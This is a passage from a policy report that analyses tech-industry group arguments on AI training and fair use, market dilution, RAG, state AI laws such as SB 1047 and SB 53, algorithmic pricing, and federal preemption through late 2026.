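The first appeals court to rule on AI training was less receptive to DisCo's approach. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that 2,243 of Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law) were original enough for copyright and that Ross had not made fair use of them. Brinsa (2026) observed in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the court cared about the model's purpose, which was to compete with Westlaw.

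Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argued for rightsholders that the ruling applies beyond legal search. The ruling certainly weakens the claim that courts should assess training by itself. But Ross built a single-purpose rival to the company whose work it copied. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), Ross's tool answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Developers of general chatbots can still argue that their products do far more than compete with any one source.

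### The missing licence fee

Rightsholders also count as harm the fees that developers would have paid them for permission to train. DisCo objected that this reasoning is circular. A court that counts the unpaid fees as harm has already assumed that training is not fair use, because developers owe no fee if it is.

The Office knew about this problem and quoted an older appeals court ruling on it, *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*. The *Texaco* court counted lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Applying that test, the Office found that markets existed or were likely for some material, such as stock photographs, national news and major record catalogues, but doubted that they would emerge for every kind of work. DisCo's complaint that the Office assumed a market is therefore unfair. The circularity remains, though, because developers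 facing lawsuits have a reason to buy licences whether or not the law requires them, and each purchase then becomes evidence of a market.

DisCo made this point about litigation, and added that developers pay mainly for accurate labels and convenient access. The Office's evidence is consistent with both sides' arguments. Shutterstock earned $104 million in a year from licensing images and other media for AI, and its chief executive said that customers wanted legally obtained pictures with good descriptions. Developers would have reason to pay for descriptions under any copyright rule, but much less reason to pay for legal sourcing if everyone were allowed to copy for free.

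Both California judges, Alsup and Vince Chhabria, who decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, agreed with DisCo that lost fees for training itself do not count as market harm. But Chhabria rejected Meta's argument that making developers pay for training text would harm the public interest, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Meta had first tried to license books from publishers, as Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors revenge* noted.

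### A novelist and a flood of novels

Market dilution is the theory that AI output can harm the market for a work by flooding it with competing works, even if none of them copies the original. The Office adopted the theory while admitting that this was "uncharted territory". It reasoned that the statute refers to any "effect" on the market, and that AI produces content so fast that human work may become hard to sell or find. DisCo called the theory the report's most harmful error.

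Suppose a romance novelist sells 10,000 books a year and earns $2 on each. A developer copies the novels, along with millions of other books, to train a model. People then use the model to publish thousands of romances, none of which contains a sentence, character or plot from the novelist's books. The novelist's sales fall to 7,000, so the novelist loses $6,000 a year.

In DisCo's view, none of the $6,000 counts, because copyright does not protect authors from competition. The novelist would have no claim if the same readers had left for a new human writer who had learned the genre from these novels. DisCo warned that the Office's theory would undo decades of rulings on reverse engineering. In *Sega v. Accolade*, for example, a court let a games company copy Sega's code to learn how to make compatible games, even though those games would compete with Sega's own.

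The Office would let a court count the whole loss. It distinguished the software cases because copying was the only way to reach functional parts of the code, which copyright does not protect. DisCo also passes over the fact that the developer copied the novels, while the human rival only read them. Those copies infringe unless something excuses them, and the fourth fair use factor concerns the market effects of that copying.

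But this creates a difficulty for the novelist. If the developer had left out only her books, the model would write romances about as well and her sales would probably still fall to 7,000, so copying her novels has almost no effect. Courts can avoid this result because they also ask what would happen if the same conduct became widespread. They would then have to compare today's market with one in which developers trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright books. If those models could also write saleable romances, most of the $6,000 loss would come from AI in general, not from unlicensed copying. The size of any harm depends on this comparison, which neither DisCo nor the Office worked through.

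The judges disagreed about dilution more than about anything else. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce countless books with very little effort. In a passage quoted by Legal Newsline, he wrote that no other use had "anything near the potential to flood the market".

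Chhabria still ruled for Meta, because the authors had not raised dilution in their complaint and had little evidence of it. According to the Mass Law Blog, they relied chiefly on press reports of AI novels on Amazon, while Meta had data showing that its model had not affected the authors' sales. The blog's account implies that a later plaintiff, such as our novelist, would have to prove that the developer's model can and will write full-length romances, that these reach the market in large numbers and that readers choose them over human work. Chhabria wrote that with better evidence, "it seems like the plaintiffs will often win".

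Some of the Office's own evidence would not meet that standard. The Office cited the case of a man whom prosecutors had charged with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. Other musicians lost money because of the fraud, not because listeners preferred the AI-generated songs.

CCIA also exaggerated the theory. It said the Office would let rightsholders block any use with a general effect on the market, even one that did not affect them. But the novelist in the example does lose money, and courts weigh harm under the fourth factor against the other three factors, so such harm does not automatically block a use.

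Chhabria also wrote that AI-generated books might barely affect famous authors but could prevent "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed. If Chhabria is right, newcomers have the most to lose from dilution. That is uncomfortable for DisCo, whose founding argument was that incumbents use the law to keep newcomers out.

### When the developer runs the search

DisCo's last complaint concerned retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up outside documents and gives the relevant passages to the model along with the user's question. DisCo said that the Office appeared to think models train on these documents. According to DisCo, models only consult the documents, users often own them, and the developer "never has access" to them.

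DisCo describes RAG correctly but misdescribes the report. The Office described RAG as retrieval and contrasted it with training. It said a system may search either an external source, such as a website, or a database into which the developer has copied material. The closest statement to the error DisCo alleges is in DisCo's own summary post, which said the Office described RAG as storing and retrieving "parts of training data".

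"Never" is also false as a description of the industry. DisCo's account fits a law firm that points a model at its own files, but not an AI search company that copies news articles into its own index, as Dow Jones has accused Perplexity of doing on a massive scale. In that arrangement, the developer makes the copies, chooses the sources and profits from the answers. Market harm is also simpler to argue. The publisher does not need a theory of dilution, because the loss comes from a full summary of a particular article, which gives readers less reason to visit the newspaper. The Office accordingly thought RAG less likely to be transformative when it produces summaries than when it produces links.

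### From the blog to the courts

In 2026 CCIA made DisCo's arguments in its own name, including in a suit by Universal, Concord and ABKCO against Anthropic. In March the three music publishers asked the court to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training Claude and in Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied in April that training was fair use and that users caused any lyrics to appear, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

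CCIA filed a brief in support of fair use that month. It argued that copyright exists to promote progress rather than to protect business models, that training is highly transformative, and that copyright does not forbid competition from new, non-infringing expression. The last argument applies to a claim of dilution but not to the claim that Claude reproduced actual lyrics, because that output would not be new expression. CCIA also told the court that several federal courts had already found training to be fair use. That is accurate, but one of those rulings was Chhabria's, in which he invited better-prepared authors to try again.

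At one hearing, Judge Lee seemed open to the view that training was fair use and that "mash-up" lyrics might be too (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At another, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Her difficulty counts against DisCo's advice to deal with outputs later. In a separate suit over more than 20,000 songs, a judge dismissed the publishers' claims but let them amend their complaint (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

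In May CCIA published a policy paper, *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asking the government to oppose any law that would narrow fair use or in effect require licences, to promote exceptions for text and data mining in trade agreements, and to encourage voluntary deals and industry standards for opting out. The paper is most persuasive on practicality. Nobody could negotiate separately with the owner of every page on the public web, and start-ups would struggle most with the cost. The Office had also doubted that licensing could cover everything. But these difficulties do not excuse a developer from licensing material that a few large publishers could easily sell.

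The paper's legal reasoning is thinner. In a footnote, CCIA defines a use as transformative if it gives data a new functional objective, "like model training". This makes training transformative by definition, whereas the Supreme Court treated transformation as a matter of degree in *Warhol*. CCIA also writes as if a transformative purpose were enough for fair use, but courts have found some transformative uses unfair, usually because of their effect on the market.

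### Where the law stood in late 2026

No court has settled the question nationally. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, described it as still open on 5 November. The Third Circuit's ruling against Ross does not bind courts in California or New York, where most of the large generative AI cases are. Plaintiffs are still filing new suits, including eight in November, according to Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

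Perlmutter still heads the Copyright Office. The Supreme Court refused to let the administration remove her while her lawsuit over the dismissal continues, according to Law360's *Trump Loses Bid To Remove Copyright Office Leader For Now*. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would make the Register, who heads the Office, a presidential appointee. A critic on Techdirt's *copyright office* page said this would make the Office much more political. A future Register could then take a different view of dilution, though judges could still ignore it.

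The next major ruling may come in New York, where newspapers, authors and other publishers are suing OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance filed a brief supporting the rightsholders on 29 October (Copyright Alliance, 2026). CCIA joined a brief supporting OpenAI and explained it in *AI and Copyrights* (2026). CCIA accepts that OpenAI trained on the plaintiffs' works without permission, so the dispute is about whether that was fair use. It calls training "among the most clearly transformative uses a court has ever evaluated", and repeats DisCo's objections to dilution and lost licence fees. It also warns against protecting "incumbent rightsholders", returning to DisCo's founding theme.

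The New York court must follow the Second Circuit, the appeals court that decided both *Google Books* and *Texaco*. *Google Books* is among CCIA's best precedents, but *Texaco* lets a court count lost fees where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. News publishers have been selling licences to AI companies, including OpenAI, since 2023, so CCIA's circularity argument will be harder to win in New York than it was in California.

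## State AI bills and the call for one federal rule (2024 to 2026)

Congress passed no general law on AI between 2024 and 2026, so state legislatures wrote most of the American rules. DisCo reviewed their work, while CCIA testified and wrote letters against particular bills. CCIA's most prominent target was California's SB 1047, which both houses of the legislature had passed by late August 2024. Other state laws dealt with what AI systems produce, such as misleading content or discriminatory decisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) explained that SB 1047 applied mainly to the companies that develop models.

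The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. According to a later California Assembly analysis, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training, build in a way to shut the model down, assess its risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. The bill also prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes an early version that also placed duties on companies that supply computing power. Amazon and Google are among the largest such companies.

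### Who should answer for misuse?

CCIA (2024) opposed SB 1047 because the bill held developers responsible for "the unforeseen uses of technology" instead of pursuing the people who misuse it. CCIA called this liability "untenable" for American companies with foreign competitors, and said it preferred voluntary measures from the White House and the federal standards agency NIST.

Punishing the misuser is sensible for most crimes people commit with AI, such as fraud. It works badly for the harms SB 1047 was about, because punishment comes too late if one misuse can kill thousands of people. A California Assembly committee was also concerned with "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems", which may involve no human wrongdoer.

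The main reply to CCIA is that only the developer can test a model before release. Users and regulators see it later, when many people may already have access to a dangerous ability. CCIA has since endorsed the premise of this reply, writing in *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that liability should fall on "the party best positioned to prevent harm". That party is the developer before release but may be someone else afterwards, particularly if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and other people have removed its safeguards. CCIA's objection was strongest for these open models.

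CCIA also overstated the bill's requirements. Developers would have had to take reasonable safeguards, not foresee everything, and a developer that had tested carefully could have pointed to its tests. But nobody knew yet what courts would consider reasonable, and the first companies taken to court would have borne the expense of finding out.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but according to CCIA's summary, he found the bill too broad and not appropriately risk-based. Eight California Democrats in Congress had asked him to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi had warned against it, so the veto is weak evidence of CCIA's influence.

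California's next attempt, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It replaced most of SB 1047's controls with disclosure requirements. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. According to a September 2025 California Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept risk assessments of models for internal use out of public view. Anthropic supported the bill, while CCIA joined a coalition letter opposing it unless amended.

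CCIA complained that SB 53 concentrated on large developers although small companies can also build dangerous models. DisCo had made the same argument in Brussels. CCIA also said the bill ignored downstream companies, which can modify a model and make it less safe. The late amendments did not resolve either complaint. In New York, CCIA asked for a veto of the RAISE Act, arguing that it would make developers liable for actions outside their control. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December 2025.

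DisCo says little about catastrophic risk in its reviews of state policy. The 2025 review mentions "safety planning" once, in passing, and the 2026 review does not discuss severe harms. DisCo's posts on the EU's Code of Practice discussed systemic risk, but mainly to dispute who should test for it and how. DisCo has also criticised the RAISE Act, so the gap may not extend to the rest of the blog. The omission matters most in the 2026 review because by then California and New York had laws on the subject and Illinois legislators had passed a bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) noted.

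### Two mid-year reviews

DisCo gave nearly the same account in July of both years. In *Halfway Through* (2025), it wrote that a group of state legislators began the year with omnibus bills on nearly every aspect of AI. By July most states, with New York as the major exception, had turned to narrower measures on housing, healthcare, education and criminal justice. DisCo's explanations included tight budgets, new leaders in several legislatures and lawsuits over other states' technology laws.

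A year later, in *Halfway Through 2026* (2026), DisCo counted well over 2,000 technology bills. More than 1,300 of them concerned AI, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. DisCo again described a move from broad proposals to bills on specific uses, and this time called legislators' approach "more sophisticated".

Other observers saw the same move towards specific uses. In *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) found that states were passing more narrow technology laws than comprehensive ones. The law firm Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026) lists automated decisions, companion chatbots, deepfakes and AI in professional services as the main subjects of new rules. The number of new laws was not growing, although DisCo's bill count might suggest it was. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted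 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

Colorado is the clearest example of the trend, but DisCo's 2026 review leaves it out. The state's 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

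DisCo's explanation from 2025, that lawmakers were watching the courts, fits Colorado better than its talk of sophistication. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the old law, and a presidential order had made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Legislators may also have decided that the law was badly designed.

### Coupons, airline seats and rent

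Pricing was one of the uses of AI that legislators took up. DisCo's *Demystifying Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) defended pricing software as a faster version of the coupon. People who clip coupons show that they care about price, so a manufacturer can charge them less without cutting the price for everyone. DisCo wrote that if a seller has to charge everyone the same, poorer customers stop buying and richer ones pay less than they would have been willing to. It concluded that restrictions would hurt low-income shoppers first.

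Its example is a half-empty flight, on which an extra passenger costs the airline almost nothing. If the airline charged everyone $289, a business traveller would buy a seat but a student would not. By charging the student $89 and the traveller $489, the airline doubles its revenue to $578, and society as a whole gains because the student flies too.

But the traveller pays $200 more than before, and the student gains less than $200 because they would never have paid $289 for the seat, so the two together are worse off. Customers as a group could be better off if there were several students for each business traveller. DisCo's example supports its claim about social welfare, but its claim about consumers depends on how many customers of each kind there are. CCIA makes the same case at greater length and acknowledges that sellers can serve more people "while still increasing profits".

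Two scholarly articles question other parts of the argument. *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (2019) points out that what people will pay need not reflect what they really want. Some customers overestimate a product, and software that identifies them can charge them more for it. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) shows how software can raise prices even among competitors that have not agreed to raise them. If one of two shops updates its prices much faster, the slower shop knows that its rival will undercut any price it sets, so it has little reason to cut. It keeps its price high, the faster shop charges slightly less, and customers of both pay more than they would in a competitive market.

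Consumer Reports' *How U.S. States are Tackling Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) counted 51 bills in 24 states in the first seven months of 2025, up from 10 in all of 2024. Most targeted software accused of helping landlords fix rents, a subject DisCo's post does not discuss. The Justice Department had made the same accusation in a lawsuit against one supplier, RealPage, which it later settled, according to Tech Policy Press' *How States Are Taking on Algorithmic Pricing*. Coupons, which a single firm offers to its own customers, do not justify competitors coordinating through shared software.

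DisCo's warning applies better to bills that would ban personalised prices than to New York's law, which requires disclosure and sets penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. Industry groups sued, arguing that the disclosure requirement forced retailers to criticise their own pricing, but a federal judge dismissed the suit, according to MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws*.

### Counting the patchwork

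CCIA's broader complaint is that national companies face different rules in every state. In November 2025, it raised concerns about an "emerging patchwork" (CCIA, 2025), and its one-page summary, *State Artificial Intelligence Landscape 2025* (2025), warned that the patchwork "could threaten the national digital economy". DisCo added in 2026 that bills with similar aims often differ in scope, terminology, duties and enforcement.

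Both publications stress how many bills legislators introduce, which is a poor measure of burden because most bills fail. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a Future of Privacy Forum report that CCIA recommends, tracked 210 bills in 42 states and found that 20, about 9%, passed. Of around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, 16 became law.

Counting laws is better, but the totals depend heavily on what each count includes. For 2025, Gluck and colleagues count 20 and New York University counts 159. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) count roughly 100 in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, but they also cover how state agencies use AI, and a rule for agencies may require nothing of a private company.

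Even a perfect count of the laws would not measure how much they differ. Suppose 16 states require a chatbot to tell users that it is not human. If one notice satisfies all 16 laws, complying with all of them takes a company little more work than complying with one. But the company has to maintain 16 versions if each state prescribes its own wording, timing and reports.

A better measure would start with laws that put duties on private developers and deployers. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) cites such an analysis by MultiState, a legislative tracking firm. The measure would also need to include how many of these laws apply to a typical company, how many add new requirements, and what compliance costs a small firm compared with a large one. Neither DisCo's 2026 review nor CCIA's 2025 report gives these figures.

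The available evidence suggests that differing state AI laws raise companies' costs but don't stop them from operating nationally. AI Frontiers knew of no clear case in which a company couldn't obey one state's AI law without breaking another's, though it conceded that differing rules can be expensive, especially for smaller firms. Pricing laws are a good example for CCIA's side. According to *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, they vary by industry, product, disclosure duty, exception, remedy and starting date. On the other hand, DisCo noted that legislators borrow ideas from one another. This spreads rules quickly but also makes them more alike, and the Institute for Family Studies found considerable agreement among the states.

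### One federal rule

Congress could end the patchwork by passing a law that preempts, or overrides, state laws. CCIA and DisCo have mostly hinted at this remedy rather than asked for it. An earlier CCIA report urged states to align their rules with federal frameworks. DisCo listed preemption among the "unresolved issues" in its 2025 review and did not mention it in 2026, although by then it was the main issue in the federal debate over state AI laws.

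| Federal move | Effect on state AI laws | Position in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Creates a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and withholds some broadband money | In effect, but not a statute |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Asks Congress to override laws it considers too burdensome | Recommendations only |
| Draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Would block state regulation of AI development for three years | Its sponsors drew a narrower bill from it |
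| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Would treat state laws that conflict with a federal regulatory scheme as preempted | A proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Would bar new state duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Not passed, and under revision |

CCIA responded cautiously to the March framework. The White House had said that Congress should "preempt state AI laws" it viewed as too burdensome (Kim and O'Brien, 2026, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*). In a statement issued the same day, CCIA president Matt Schruers praised the framework's urgency and warned against rules "not calibrated for risk", but did not mention preemption (CCIA, 2026).

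TechNet, the association of technology executives, welcomed the June draft as a chance to avoid "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation". CCIA does not appear to have made a similar statement. It may have disagreed internally or preferred to lobby in private, but that is a guess.

The 269-page draft, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, combined the freeze on state laws with federal duties for the most advanced developers. In the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission refused to support it. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that in July the FRONTIER Act took up the draft's plans for audits and transparency reports. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved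 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

The FRONTIER Act would do little about the patchwork DisCo described. States could still regulate deployers and users of AI and protect minors, so most rules on chatbots and pricing would probably survive. This follows from CCIA's 2024 request that lawmakers regulate harmful uses and leave the technology alone, since state rules vary most on uses. In November, Trahan also proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in force. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which makes that version more likely to pass. Companies would then still have to follow the stricter states' rules, and someone would have to decide which laws count as more protective.

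Defenders of state laws make legal and practical arguments. EPIC contends that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the authority to override state law, which would leave the decision to Congress. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, warned against a repeat of the moratorium that failed earlier that year. AI Frontiers objected that such a moratorium would remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones, and argued that sensible state rules help adoption by building public trust. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* says the complaint about differing rules "rings hollow" and notes that Republicans such as Senator Marsha Blackburn have defended the states' role.

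The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged universal preemption "likely unnecessary for now" because nobody yet knows which rules work best, but thought Congress could reasonably start with national security risks. That division makes sense because a developer trains one model for the whole country. California's rules on training therefore affect people in Texas who never voted for them, while a state's rules on rent or hiring mostly concern its own residents. DisCo had called the states "frontline laboratories" in 2025, which is close to the defenders' case for letting them experiment.

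### Requests and results

CCIA's record with individual state bills is mixed. In 2025 it joined coalition letters against two California bills on chatbots and young people. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which CCIA said would effectively ban any chatbot that children could reach, but signed SB 243, which covers conversations about self-harm and features that encourage heavy use. Since CCIA opposed both bills in similar letters, the veto alone is weak evidence of its influence. CCIA also testified at Colorado's special session on AI in August 2025, but the executive order and the two lawsuits are at least as plausible an explanation for the 2026 replacement as that testimony.

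CCIA's best claim to have influenced a state bill is in New Hampshire, where it requested a specific change and a matching change followed. The original draft of a chatbot bill contained a private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company themselves. CCIA testified against the draft, worked with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsors to remove the provision, and then testified in favour of the amendments. This account is CCIA's own, however, and its report identifies the bill as HB 143 in one place and SB 263 in another. Confirmation from a sponsor would make the evidence much stronger.
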